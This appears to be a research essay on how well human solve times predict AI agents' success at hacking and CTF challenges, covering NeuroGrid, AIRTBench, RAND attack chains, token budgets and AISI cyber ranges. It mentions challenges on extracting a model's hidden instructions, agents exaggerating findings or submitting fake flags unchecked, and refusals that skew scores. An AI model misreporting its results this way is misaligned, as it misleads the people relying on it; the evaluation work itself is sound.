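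Some failures have no human equivalent, so human solve time can't predict them. In a network defense competition, one server played an animation of an aquarium whenever someone logged in. A person could have ignored it, but the text pictures of fish filled Claude's working memory. The system then passed a summary of what had happened to a fresh copy of Claude, which lost track of the attempt to log in.

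### NeuroGrid's difficulty tiers

The largest head-to-head event was NeuroGrid, which Hack The Box ran in November 2025. Over 72 hours, 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of 36 challenges, which covered nine domains and four levels of difficulty. People supervised the AI agents and could step in.

The AI teams' advantage over human teams rose and then fell as challenges got harder. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a March 2026 report from Hack The Box, gives the average ratio of the AI teams' solve rate to the human teams' as 2.40 on very easy challenges, 3.89 on medium ones and 2.97 on hard ones. If harder tasks for people were increasingly out of reach for AI, this ratio should have fallen steadily from one level to the next. Hack The Box calls the pattern a "difficulty paradox" and takes the drop on hard challenges as a sign that AI was reaching its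 limit.

The paradox mostly disappears if the comparison uses odds, as item response theory does. On very easy challenges, AI teams solved 42.6% and human teams 19.1%, so the AI teams' odds of success were about 3.1 times as high. On easy challenges the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%, and the AI teams' odds were about 4.0 times as high. Rates on the harder levels were probably low for both sides, and at low rates the ratio of odds is close to the ratio of solve rates. Across the four levels, the AI teams' odds were therefore roughly 3, 4, 4 and 3 times the human teams' odds.

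The Rasch model predicts a constant advantage in odds when one group is more able but both groups agree on which tasks are harder. NeuroGrid's tiers are therefore better evidence of this agreement between people and AI-assisted teams than of a limit on AI. The order of difficulty of individual challenges could still differ between the two groups, because such differences could cancel out within a tier.

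The ratio for hard challenges is also very uncertain. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged them. If one of 958 human teams and one of 120 AI teams solve a challenge, its ratio is about 8, based on only two solves. A few challenges like this could easily move the average for a tier.

Every AI team failed the same three challenges. The best AI team solved 32 of the 36, while the best human team solved them all. This is weak evidence that some tasks are beyond AI, because there were eight times as many human teams. If one team in 200 on each side could solve a given challenge, at least one of the 958 human teams would almost certainly solve it, but there would be a more than even chance that none of the 120 AI teams would. To show that the three challenges were unusually hard for AI, Hack The Box would need to report how many human teams solved them.

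#### Domains and elite teams

The AI teams' advantage in NeuroGrid varied more between domains than between tiers, from 1.68 times the human solve rate in forensics to 5.15 times in secure coding. Forensics was their weakest domain relative to people, whereas in the campus contest agents had a clear advantage in forensics and a slight deficit in reverse engineering. Two events can use the same category name for quite different work, and with only a few challenges in each category, one unusual challenge can change the result. An evaluator therefore couldn't safely use the category to correct human solve times.

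The AI teams' overall solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' rate, but only 1.69 times when comparing the top 5% of each group. Hack The Box concludes that elite people nearly match AI in capability and that AI mainly makes them faster. But the top 5% of the AI teams is only about six teams. A high human solve rate also limits how large the ratio can be. If elite human teams solve 60% of the challenges, an AI team that solves all of them has a ratio of only 1.67.

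Hack The Box sells security training, and its report advises companies to invest in such training. The solve counts may well be accurate, but some of the interpretation favors human experts. For example, the report describes coding and reverse engineering as close to parity among elite teams, even though the ratios of 2.09 and 2.17 mean that AI teams solved about twice as many challenges.

### CAI's speed and the difficulty labels

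An earlier paper, *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., April 2025), compared speed instead of solve rates. It compared CAI's times on 54 exercises with those of the fastest person on each, and found that CAI was 11 times as fast in total. This comparison favors CAI because it used the combination of model and agent design that did best on each exercise.

| Difficulty label | Fastest people, total time | CAI, total time | CAI's speed relative to people |
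|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 9 days 20 hours | 18 minutes | 799 times |
| Easy | 7 hours 11 minutes | 7 hours 21 minutes | 0.98 times |
| Medium | 4 days 2 hours | 8 hours 16 minutes | 11 times |
| Hard | 9 hours 36 minutes | 10 hours 32 minutes | 0.91 times |
| Insane | 3 hours 5 minutes | 4 hours 47 minutes | 0.65 times |

CAI's speed advantage doesn't fall steadily with the difficulty label, and the human times don't rise with it either. The fastest people apparently needed almost ten days for the very easy exercises and three hours for the "insane" one. Three challenges account for about 96% of the human time in the very easy group. The first person to solve one of them took nearly five days, while CAI took 19 seconds. Most of those five days probably passed before anyone tried the challenge, since it seems unlikely that anyone worked for days on a very easy one.

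The labels also vary with the kind of task. The very easy group consists of short, self-contained challenges. Hack The Box "machines", simulated computers that the contestant must take over, account for nearly all the time in the hard and insane groups, and the insane group contains just one. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note that people compete much harder on the machines, which makes the human times for them more realistic.

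CAI was faster than the first human solver on only one of the 11 machines, but its relative speed didn't get worse as the machines got harder. Based on total times at each difficulty level, its speed was 0.40 times that of the first human solvers on easy machines, 0.52 on medium ones, 0.74 on hard ones and 0.65 on the insane one. With so few machines this is weak evidence, but it goes against the paper's statement that the gap widens with difficulty.

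The category totals have the same problem. CAI appears to be 774 times as fast as people in reverse engineering and less than half as fast in cryptography, the opposite of what the campus contest would suggest. The reverse engineering figure comes almost entirely from the five-day challenge. In cryptography, CAI beat the first human solver on five of the six Hack The Box challenges that the paper lists, so a few slow exercises from elsewhere must account for the low ratio. The median ratio for individual exercises would have been much more informative than a ratio of totals.

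### Choices that look like difficulty

When people and agents attempt the same challenges, researchers don't have to estimate human solve times, and new challenges prevent agents from recalling published solutions. But people in a competition choose which challenges to work on, and a solve rate calculated across all teams counts each skipped challenge as a failure.

Suppose two challenges are equally difficult, so that 60% of the teams that try either one solve it. If 40 of 43 teams try the first and only ten try the second, the solve rates across all 43 teams will be 56% and 14%. Agents that try both and solve each 60% of the time will seem slightly better than the teams on the first and far better on the second. Agents rarely have to choose which challenges to try. The researchers in the campus contest ran every agent on every challenge, and Anthropic ran several copies of Claude at once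 on different challenges.

Human teams skipping challenges might explain part of the agents' advantage on the campus contest's web challenges, which only 7% of human teams solved. Hack The Box already records when a participant first opens a challenge, so to correct for skipping in its own events, it could report the share of teams that solved a challenge among those that opened it. Some of those teams would still have given up after a quick look.

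Self-selection is less of a problem for the order of difficulty than for solve rates. Petrov and Volkov invited nine companies that build hacking agents to their first event, but none entered, so the AI entrants were hardly representative. The human entrants ranged from casual players to professionals. Stronger entrants on either side would raise the solve rates on most challenges but would probably leave the order of difficulty roughly unchanged.

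Human oversight is more likely to hide reversals. A person supervising an agent will tend to step in when it is stuck on something that people find easy, and those are the failures an evaluator most needs to see. When the developers of the proprietary agent in the campus contest later gave it some help with the five challenges it had failed, it solved two. NeuroGrid's results include this kind of help, so they probably understate how much unaided agents differ from people.

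New competitions may not offer a clean comparison between people and agents, because agents now play on the human teams. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark had accounts for agents. Using the 2026 times as human solve times would therefore mean comparing agents partly with other agents. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the event, compared with 26 hours two years earlier, but the challenges, contestants and tools had all changed, and Hack The Box can't say how much each contributed.

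## Platform records and retests of challenges people had tried before

Records from before capable agents existed avoid the problem of agents playing on human teams. An evaluator can run agents on the same challenges later and compare the results. But platforms usually keep records to run a contest or award points, so their timestamps may be a poor measure of how long people worked on a challenge.

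The earliest retests used these records only to rank a model. *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (2024) compared GPT-4 with 1,176 teams from the qualifying round of CSAW 2023, a student contest. GPT-4 solved 12 of 26 challenges, twice the teams' average, and would have finished 135th. Its rank doesn't show whether the 12 challenges it solved were the ones most teams solved.

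*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports that its agent solved 19 of the 46 challenges from picoCTF 2024, a contest run by Carnegie Mellon University, which put it in the top 23.6% of teams. The study also compared the agent with people of similar overall skill, an approach similar to differential item functioning. The agent nearly matched them in forensics and binary exploitation but did worse in web and miscellaneous challenges. This suggests that some kinds of challenge were relatively harder for the agent than for people, though a category average can hide large differences between challenges.

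### Solve rates and hours in AIRTBench

*AIRTBench* allows people and AI models to be compared on individual challenges. Its 70 challenges come from Crucible, a free practice platform run by the security company Dreadnode. Twelve models attempted each challenge ten times (about five times for GPT-4.5), with up to 100 steps per attempt and the same description and starter code that people receive. Human results are available for 27 of the challenges, including how many people tried, how many succeeded and how many hours they took on average. The table shows nine of these challenges, with the AI success rate averaged over the twelve models.

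| Challenge | People who solved it | Average human hours | Agent runs that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppeteer 2 | 92% | 7.3 | 73% |
| Bear 4 | 82% | 41.6 | 71% |
| Puppeteer 4 | 60% | 80.2 | 2.5% |
| Mumble | 54% | 128.2 | 45% |
| Canadian Eh | 38% | 5.9 | 40% |
| Popcorn | 38% | 77.3 | 0% |
| Extractor | 28% | 18.7 | 1% |
| Turtle | 6% | 1,296.5 | 2.5% |
| Brig 1 | 6% | 2,439.9 | 0% |

Across all 27 challenges, the rank correlation between the human solve rate and the agents' success is about 0.83. For average human hours, counting shorter times as easier, it is only about 0.59. The two human measures have a rank correlation of about 0.69 with each other, so the solve rate is closer to the agents' order of difficulty than to the order based on human hours. After controlling for the solve rate, the rank correlation between hours and agent success is only about 0.04.

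Turtle shows how much the choice of measure matters. People who solved it took an average of 1,296.5 hours, or 54 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 each solved it in one run out of ten, taking 9 minutes, 18 minutes and 20 seconds respectively. *AIRTBench* reports efficiency advantages of more than 5,000 times for AI on hard challenges, and by these figures Turtle looks like an extreme case of a task that is slow for people and easy for AI.

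Turtle was very hard for both people and agents, despite the agents' short solve times. Only 4 of 69 people and 3 of about 115 agent runs solved it. The agents' times include only those three successful runs. The human average time comes from only four people, and two of them returning to the challenge after three and a half months would be enough to produce it.

The Bear 4 challenge, which took people 41.6 hours on average and several models about a minute, has a milder version of the same problem. It was easy for both groups, since 82% of people and 71% of agent runs solved it.

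### What the clock counted

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 400 days of records from the same platform. It measures solve time from a user's first submission to the successful one, including all breaks, whether a night's sleep or three months in which the user forgot about the challenge. It excludes any reading and thinking before the first submission. The hours in *AIRTBench* were very likely measured in a similar way.

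Averages are distorted much more than medians when a few people return to a challenge long after starting it. The median successful user took 22 minutes, yet the average times for individual challenges range from 11 hours to more than 1,900 hours. On a challenge called What Is the Flag 4, people who worked by hand took 321 hours on average, but Mulla and colleagues also give a time of 3.9 minutes for them, which must be a median. Both figures can be correct. For example, if nine of ten solvers need four minutes and the tenth comes back after four months, the average is 288 hours and the median is four minutes.

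The two papers cover the same 27 challenges but count different numbers of users, so comparing them gives a rough check of how stable each measure is. Solve rates put the challenges in almost the same order in both papers, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The rank correlation for average hours is lower, at 0.80. In both papers, about half of users solved What Is the Flag 4, but the average time is 11.5 hours in *AIRTBench* and 288 hours in the other paper, about 25 times as long.

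Unstable averages partly explain why hours predicted agent success less well. A standard correction for this noise raises the correlation only from 0.59 to about 0.66, though the correction is probably too small because the two sets of records likely share many users. The rest of the shortfall may arise because elapsed time partly reflects how casually people approached a challenge, which would be true even if the averages were perfectly stable. Replacing the hours in *AIRTBench* with those from Mulla and colleagues doesn't help either, since the correlation with agent success is then about 0.55.

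The same logs could provide better measures of effort. Mulla and colleagues group submissions into sessions, starting a new one after a gap of more than five minutes. The total length of a user's sessions would underestimate effort because it leaves out work done away from the platform, while elapsed time overestimates effort. The true figure probably lies between the two. The median times that Petrov and Volkov took from Hack The Box include the initial reading, but they also include overnight breaks.

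Solve rates also have flaws. The median time spent on an unsolved challenge was 42 minutes, so many recorded failures probably came from people losing interest. People also chose which challenges to try, which matters most for challenges in a series. In *AIRTBench*, 146 people tried Puppeteer 1 but only 73 tried Puppeteer 4, and those 73 were probably more skilled or determined than the people who stopped earlier.

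#### The mismatches that remain

Some differences remain despite these objections. People solved Puppeteer 4 and Mumble at similar rates, 60% and 54%, and took longer on Mumble, but agents solved Mumble 18 times as often as Puppeteer 4. Even if everyone who tried Puppeteer 1 but never reached Puppeteer 4 would have failed Puppeteer 4, the human solve rate would be 30%, still far above the agents' 2.5%. Puppeteer 4 and Mumble both involve tricking a language model with carefully chosen text, so the broad category doesn't explain the difference. Puppeteer 4 does seem to be harder for these agents than for people, although only 26 people tried Mumble.

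Popcorn and Canadian Eh had the same human solve rate, 10 of 26 people, but agents succeeded in 40% of their runs on Canadian Eh and none on Popcorn. Mulla and colleagues classified 85% of Popcorn's users as using automation, such as a script that tries hundreds of messages, and none of the others solved it. On Canadian Eh, 23% used automation. Popcorn's human solve rate therefore mostly reflects what people could do with scripts. The agents could write scripts too, but the platform limited how fast they could send requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each hit that limit in more than a third of their runs.

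On some challenges, human solve rates predicted the agents' results better than the designers' difficulty labels did. Extractor, Extractor 2 and Probe, which require getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions, are all labelled easy, but only 22% to 31% of people solved them. The agents succeeded twice in all their runs on the three challenges.

Nearly all the challenges in *AIRTBench* are public and the agents had internet access, so a walkthrough could have made some challenges easier for AI than the platform's human records suggest. The paper can't show how much the agents relied on published help.

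### Three slow first solves on Hack The Box

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues provide another test of elapsed time. They timed their agent, CAI, on exercises for which the human times are all first solves from Hack The Box. The comparison includes only exercises that CAI completed, sometimes with human help, so it can show whether human times predict the agent's speed but not whether they predict its success.

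On the 11 machines, the rank correlation between human and agent times is about 0.85. On the 18 shorter challenges it is about 0.10, largely because three of them have first solve times of more than two days, although Hack The Box rates all three "very easy". For the other 15, the correlation is about 0.65.

Dropping results after seeing them is risky, and there are only 15 challenges. Still, those three times probably consist mostly of days when nobody was trying the challenge. The machines attract more competition, and when many strong players start as soon as a task appears, the fastest players' elapsed time is close to their working time.

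### RAND's attack chains

RAND collected its data on human performance in a controlled experiment rather than from a platform. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, attempted three attack chains, each a sequence of linked steps. The chains covered network operations, attacks on an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half the participants could use AI chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and they had eight hours to work.

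AI help made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed the chains. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for novices with AI and 5 points higher for technical participants with AI, but nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI. Half of the people with AI access had a chatbot refuse a request. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, though this result could also be due to chance.

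In April 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs its own commands, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

A forecast based on the human results would have had the agent failing at least some of the harder chains. The retest doesn't show whether the order of difficulty was the same for the agent as for people, because the agent completed all three chains and "under an hour" could mean five minutes or fifty-five. The agent may have needed much longer on the chains that defeated people, or it may have found all three about equally easy. Times, costs and failed steps for each chain could show which. Each run would have to start with a fresh copy of the target, because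 RAND saw one model save time and money by building on what another had already done to the target.

The human results also do little to rank the hardest chains. If nearly everyone fails two chains in eight hours, the results show that both are harder than the easiest chain but give little evidence of which of the two is harder. RAND's chains consist of separate questions, so a better comparison would use the question where each person stopped. Novices gained most from AI on the first questions, which suggests that these stopping points would add useful detail.

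RAND studied lower-skilled attackers, so its result doesn't prove that the agent solved tasks that take an expert more than eight hours. A specialist might need only two hours for a chain that these attackers can't finish in a working day. Lyptus Research put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 3.2 hours of professional time, so success on a two-hour chain would not be surprising. RAND would need to time experts on the same chains to compare the retest with a time horizon.

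The retest also doesn't show whether the newer models or the tools made the difference. In August 2025, chatbots gave advice to people who had to understand it, type the commands and report what happened. Claude Code did all of this itself, with newer models. Running the 2025 models as agents, and giving a new group of people the 2026 models as chatbots, would separate these effects.

### When human times include AI

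Retests need solve times from people who worked without AI, and competitions may no longer provide them. The best long-running evidence comes from *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which compares six years of picoCTF competitions. The 2026 event had 14,286 participants over ten days.

| Hard picoCTF challenges | 2021 to 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to first solve | 40 to 340 minutes, depending on the year | 5 minutes |
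| Average share of the field solving each one | 5% to 7% | Above 18% |
| Share solved by teams ranked 6 to 50 | 71% to 92% | 100% |

Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most plausible main cause, but they infer this from the pattern, because the platform can't see what tools people use on their own computers. Some of the evidence is direct. Logs from 2026 show automated scanning and wrong answers arriving faster than a person could send them. Some participants wrote to the organisers to explain that their agents had found fake flags online and submitted them without checking.

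The paper considers easier challenges, leaked answers and stronger competitors as other explanations for the faster solves. The fast solves began as soon as the competition opened, which is good evidence against leaks, because leaked answers usually produce a later burst of solves among weaker teams. The case against easier challenges is weaker because it relies on the organisers' judgment that difficulty stayed the same. Reusing a few unpublished challenges each year would have checked this. Stronger competitors could explain some of the improvement, but probably not a sudden drop from about 40 minutes in 2025 to five minutes in 2026.

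A fall from 40 minutes to five halves the time three times. If an evaluator used the 2026 times as human times, agents' horizons on these challenges would shrink to an eighth without any change in the agents. The error would also vary between challenges, because AI helps more with some than with others.

That second error could make human time look like a better predictor than it is. Suppose two challenges each take an unaided team 40 minutes, and an agent can solve one in two minutes but can't solve the other. Human time can't be used to predict which one the agent will solve. Once teams use the same kind of agent, the recorded first solve times become two minutes and 40 minutes, which predict the agent's results perfectly, but only because the two-minute time is itself an AI result.

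AI use most easily affects first solve times, because one team with a good agent can change them. Median solve times change less until AI use is common, which it may already be. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 2 teams completed every challenge in the company's yearly contest in 2024, 3 in 2025 and 15 in 2026, but also that the number and mix of challenges changed.

Asking teams to register their agents doesn't solve the problem. Pogorelec reports that registered agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags in the 2026 event. Removing those accounts would not remove flags that people found with an AI model's help and submitted from ordinary accounts.

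Solve times from before about 2023 mostly come from people working without AI, but solutions to those challenges have had years to spread online and into training data. New challenges have no published solutions, but their recorded times may include AI help. Using private challenges and supervising the solvers would avoid both problems but cost much more. Kearns and colleagues expect meaningful competition between people to move to classrooms, clubs and local events, where participants can see how others work. Evaluators could time people there on unpublished challenges, though most would be students, so their times would need adjusting to estimate an expert's.

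## Experiments that change the budget, the tools or the scope

Better timing of people would improve only the human side of the comparison. An agent's success also depends on its token budget, its tools and how precisely someone has pointed it at the target. Several evaluators have changed one of these conditions while keeping the tasks, and therefore the human solve times, the same. If an agent then solves tasks it used to fail, at least part of the difficulty came from the test setup.

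### What a larger budget does to a horizon

GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours on the Lyptus tasks with a budget of two million tokens per attempt. The Decoder reports that its horizon was 10.5 hours with ten million tokens. The difference is about 1.8 doublings, or roughly ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus measured for recent models.

The extra tokens may not account for the whole rise from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. According to the online summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed, so those tasks also got a second attempt. If attempts were independent and success fell at METR's usual rate of 0.6 in log-odds per doubling of human time, the second attempt alone would move the 50% point from 3.1 hours to about 8.6. The real effect is probably much smaller, because repeated runs on one task usually have the same result,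 at least in software. Rerunning the failures at two million tokens as well would measure this effect. The 10.5 hours may also be an extrapolation, since the longest human time in the summary is 6.8 hours.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a more systematic test. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, raised the limits on some of their private tasks to 50 million tokens (AISI) or 1,000 turns (Irregular). They also condensed the record of earlier work so that long attempts fitted into the model's working memory. Models released in November 2025 kept improving as the budget grew, while older models gained less. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10, so on some tasks agents fail only because the budget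 is a few dollars too small.

AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where these gains stop. On 71 CTF challenges, all ten models they analysed were still improving at 50 million tokens, though they counted a model as improving if its success rate was rising by as little as one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. On two software benchmarks, going beyond the usual budgets added only 0.3 and 1.3 points, so a budget correction based on software tasks could be badly wrong for hacking.

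A token cap can also make human time look like a better predictor than it is. With enough tokens, a hypothetical agent might solve 80% of tasks of any length, using 500,000 tokens for every hour a person would take. Under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, it would fail every task longer than five hours. Human time would predict those failures perfectly, but only because it predicts when the tokens run out. Raising the cap to ten million would move the cutoff to 20 hours.

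Real agents are less regular than this, and it isn't clear how much of the observed decline in success with human time this explains. AISI says that some of its harder tasks were solved only late in long attempts, which is consistent with this explanation. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models' gains were concentrated on harder challenges, but they define "harder" by how often AI models fail, and the easiest challenges had little room for improvement. A more direct check would be to cut off AISI's 50-million-token attempts at several lower limits and compare how steeply success falls with human time at each limit.

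This check would work only for models that still fail enough tasks. The newest models fail too few when UK AISI lifts its usual cap of 2.5 million tokens, so their time horizons depend on a limit that the institute chose.

### Agents that waste the extra tokens

More tokens don't help every agent. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which several governments' AI institutes ran two open-source models, called E and F, on Cybench and on InterCode-CTF, the beginner set that Lyptus also uses. Doubling model E's token cap from 2.5 million to five million barely changed its success rate, even though the model had used up the smaller budget in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts.

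The logs contain a possible explanation. In 55% of Model E's attempts, consecutive reasoning steps were nearly identical, and in 29% the agent made an identical tool call at least three times in a row. Model F reached the limit in only 19% of its failed Cybench attempts, mostly because it gave up earlier. Running out of tokens is therefore poor evidence that an agent needed more of them, and an evaluator has to raise the cap to find out whether it did.

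In *Beyond Success Rate*, a cost study from July 2026, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer found large differences between newer models. They ran agents on 39 Cybench challenges, with three attempts at each and a limit of $2.10 per attempt. Afterwards, they counted every attempt that had cost more than $0.80 as a failure.

| Model | Success within $0.80 | Success within $2.10 | Gain in points (95% interval) |
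|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |

Kassianik and colleagues did not rerun the agents at the lower limit. This probably matters little, because the agents didn't know their budgets and would have behaved the same way until the money ran out. The method can't show what the agents would have gained from a budget above $2.10.

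GPT-5.5 gained little from a larger budget because it had already solved nearly everything. Model E also gained little, because it kept repeating itself without making progress. The benefit of a larger budget also depends on the kind of task. On defensive questions about recorded attacks on a company, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

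### Tools, faults and refusals

In the joint exercise, the institutes also removed either the agents' command-line tools or their Python tool, but left the underlying programs installed. The agents usually worked around the loss, for example by starting Python from the command line. Their success rates fell slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant. Without the Python tool, however, token use on InterCode-CTF rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. Under a tighter token cap, such workarounds could easily turn successes into failures.

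This was a mild test, because the agents could still do everything they could do before. In some of the competitions, agents lacked a display or a way to interact with a live server, which are much harder to replace. The more relevant experiment is to add such tools. Kassianik and colleagues cite a study of an agent called EnIGMA (Abramovich and colleagues, 2025), which found that interactive debugging and connection tools substantially helped agents find vulnerabilities.

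Broken environments are harder to tell apart from difficult tasks. When Seah and colleagues had a language model scan the InterCode-CTF logs, it flagged failed internet access on almost all of the roughly 40 tasks that the agents usually failed, and on very few of the others. Those tasks may have needed a connection that the test didn't provide, or their difficulty may have caused the connection errors, since a stuck agent tries more things, including downloading new programs. The scan usually found missing programs in the same attempts, which fits either explanation. Rerunning the tasks with a working connection would show which is right.

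Refusals can have a larger effect than any tool. In the cost study, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of its 117 Cybench attempts and scored 9.4%. It scored 87.2% after the researchers' account passed one of OpenAI's verification checks. Verification may not explain the whole change, since the score of GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the family, fell from 79.5% to 72.6% between the same two runs. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, so its score of zero does not measure its skill.

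When an agent refuses some kinds of task more often than others, refusals can change which tasks look hard as well as lower its score. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering. AISI repeated those attempts. An evaluator who counted them as failures would have found reverse engineering harder for this model than human time predicts, and might have attributed the difference to the tasks themselves.

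### Knowing where to look

Most challenges tell the solver which system to attack. In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz compare this with a wider search for the same flaws. They built ten web challenges based on real security failures and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the second half of 2025. An experienced penetration tester, someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, had already solved all ten. Each model solved the same nine for less than $10 per success, including the cost of failed attempts.

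The researchers then asked the agents to find flaws anywhere on the domain that hosted all the challenges. The agents no longer found all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites and tested for superficial problems, while the human tester focused on whatever looked promising.

This is good evidence that a wider scope makes the work harder for agents, but weaker evidence of a gap between agents and people, because the report gives no human times for either version. A person would also need longer to search ten sites than to attack one. If the tester needed about twice as long, human time would have predicted the agents' extra cost quite well. The claim that people handle a wide search better is based on what the researchers saw the tester do.

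Two of the ten challenges are more convincing as reversals. One depended on finding a folder left open to the public, which Wiz Research and Irregular describe as a quick find for an experienced tester. The agents wrote their own lists of folder names to try instead of using a standard search tool, and they failed whenever the right name wasn't on the list. The researchers think specific instructions about tools would have helped, so the setup may explain part of this gap. The other is the one challenge that no agent solved. The necessary information was in public code stored on another company's site, and none of the agents looked there.

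The report also describes an investigation of a real break-in, in which an agent made about 500 tool calls over an hour without finding the cause. A human investigator found it in about five minutes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agent kept working on three locations the researchers had given it from an initial scan. The human investigator started after watching the agent fail, and ran a new scan that covered nearly six times as many possible locations. Giving the results of the larger scan to a second agent would have shown how much of the gap came from a bad starting point.

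*AgentCyberRange* (2026) tests agents on simulated networks. GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 32% of single attempts on this benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.7 in about 12%. The paper reports that agents spend much of their budget finding services they can reach and trying to break into them. People attacking an unfamiliar network also spend a lot of their time this way, so it would be useful to compare the share of human hours and the share of agent tokens that go into this work.

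Even the wide search by Wiz Research and Irregular used flags, so the agents had a clear sign of success. The researchers observed that without one, agents report more false findings and exaggerate minor ones. A real intrusion may therefore be harder for an agent than a CTF challenge that takes a human the same time.

### Attacks with many steps

Irregular's own tests show the sharpest contrast between short tasks and long attacks. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes private "atomic" tasks, each of which tests one basic skill. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3 Codex, the model scored 86% on atomic tasks in network security, 72% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and 53% in evading detection. It completed no scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks, even with up to 1,000 tool calls per attempt.

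Arithmetic explains part of this contrast. An agent that gets each step right 86% of the time completes a chain of ten independent steps 22% of the time, and one that gets each step right 72% of the time completes it 4% of the time. The model could therefore fail every scenario without being especially weak at long attacks. Irregular thinks it does have such a weakness, however. It observed that the model often found a plausible way in but couldn't keep its reasoning coherent across stages or adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of the preceding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, similarly attributes failures to unreliable sequencing rather than missing techniques, and adds that a different scaffold might change the result.

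Irregular gives no human times for the scenarios, so nobody can tell whether human time would have predicted these failures. On METR's usual slope, the model's 3.1-hour horizon implies a success rate of about 15% on a task that takes an expert 24 hours.

*Autonomous Adversary* (2026) tried to separate planning from execution in a study of AI agents on attack chains. When experts broke a nine-step attack into separate tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 both completed all nine. When the models had to plan the tasks themselves, they completed 50% and 46%. In fully autonomous runs, Sonnet 4.5 completed 80% and GPT-5.1 only 20%. This suggests that the models could carry out the steps of the attack but failed mostly at planning them. However, the percentages probably refer to different lists of tasks, since 46% isn't a possible score out of nine. Sonnet 4.5's 80% is also inconsistent with the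 idea that more freedom always lowers success. Some other models stalled early even with the experts' plan.

#### The institute's cyber ranges

AISI's ranges offer the best comparison of AI success on long attacks with human solve time. The Last Ones, a 32-step range estimated to take a human 20 hours, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network, which nobody defends, and has a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt.

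Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps. In April, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. The seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, just over halfway. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, according to AISI, and GPT-5.5 did so in three.

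If the chance of getting stuck were the same at each of the 32 steps, completing the attack 30% of the time would require 96.3% reliability per step, and completing it 60% of the time would require 98.4%. So a small improvement in reliability that would hardly show up on short tasks could double the completion rate.

The range may also be harder for AI than its estimated human time of 20 hours suggests. The newer Mythos Preview never failed AISI's six longest CTF tasks, even with a fortieth of the tokens. If METR's slope holds, a model that completes 60% of 20-hour tasks should solve about 70% to 77% of tasks that take humans 8 to 12 hours, and would have at most a 21% chance of solving all six. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single range whose human time is an estimate.

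AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it. AISI found that the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure doesn't show that industrial systems are hard for AI. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts. The human time for the attack was the same in both tests, so the difficulty of those sections was specific to the earlier version. As Kovacs reported, GPT-6 has since beaten the hardest range AISI has built.

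Later models don't always get further. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks. On The Last Ones it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and overall got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July, also did significantly worse on this range than the latest frontier models. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

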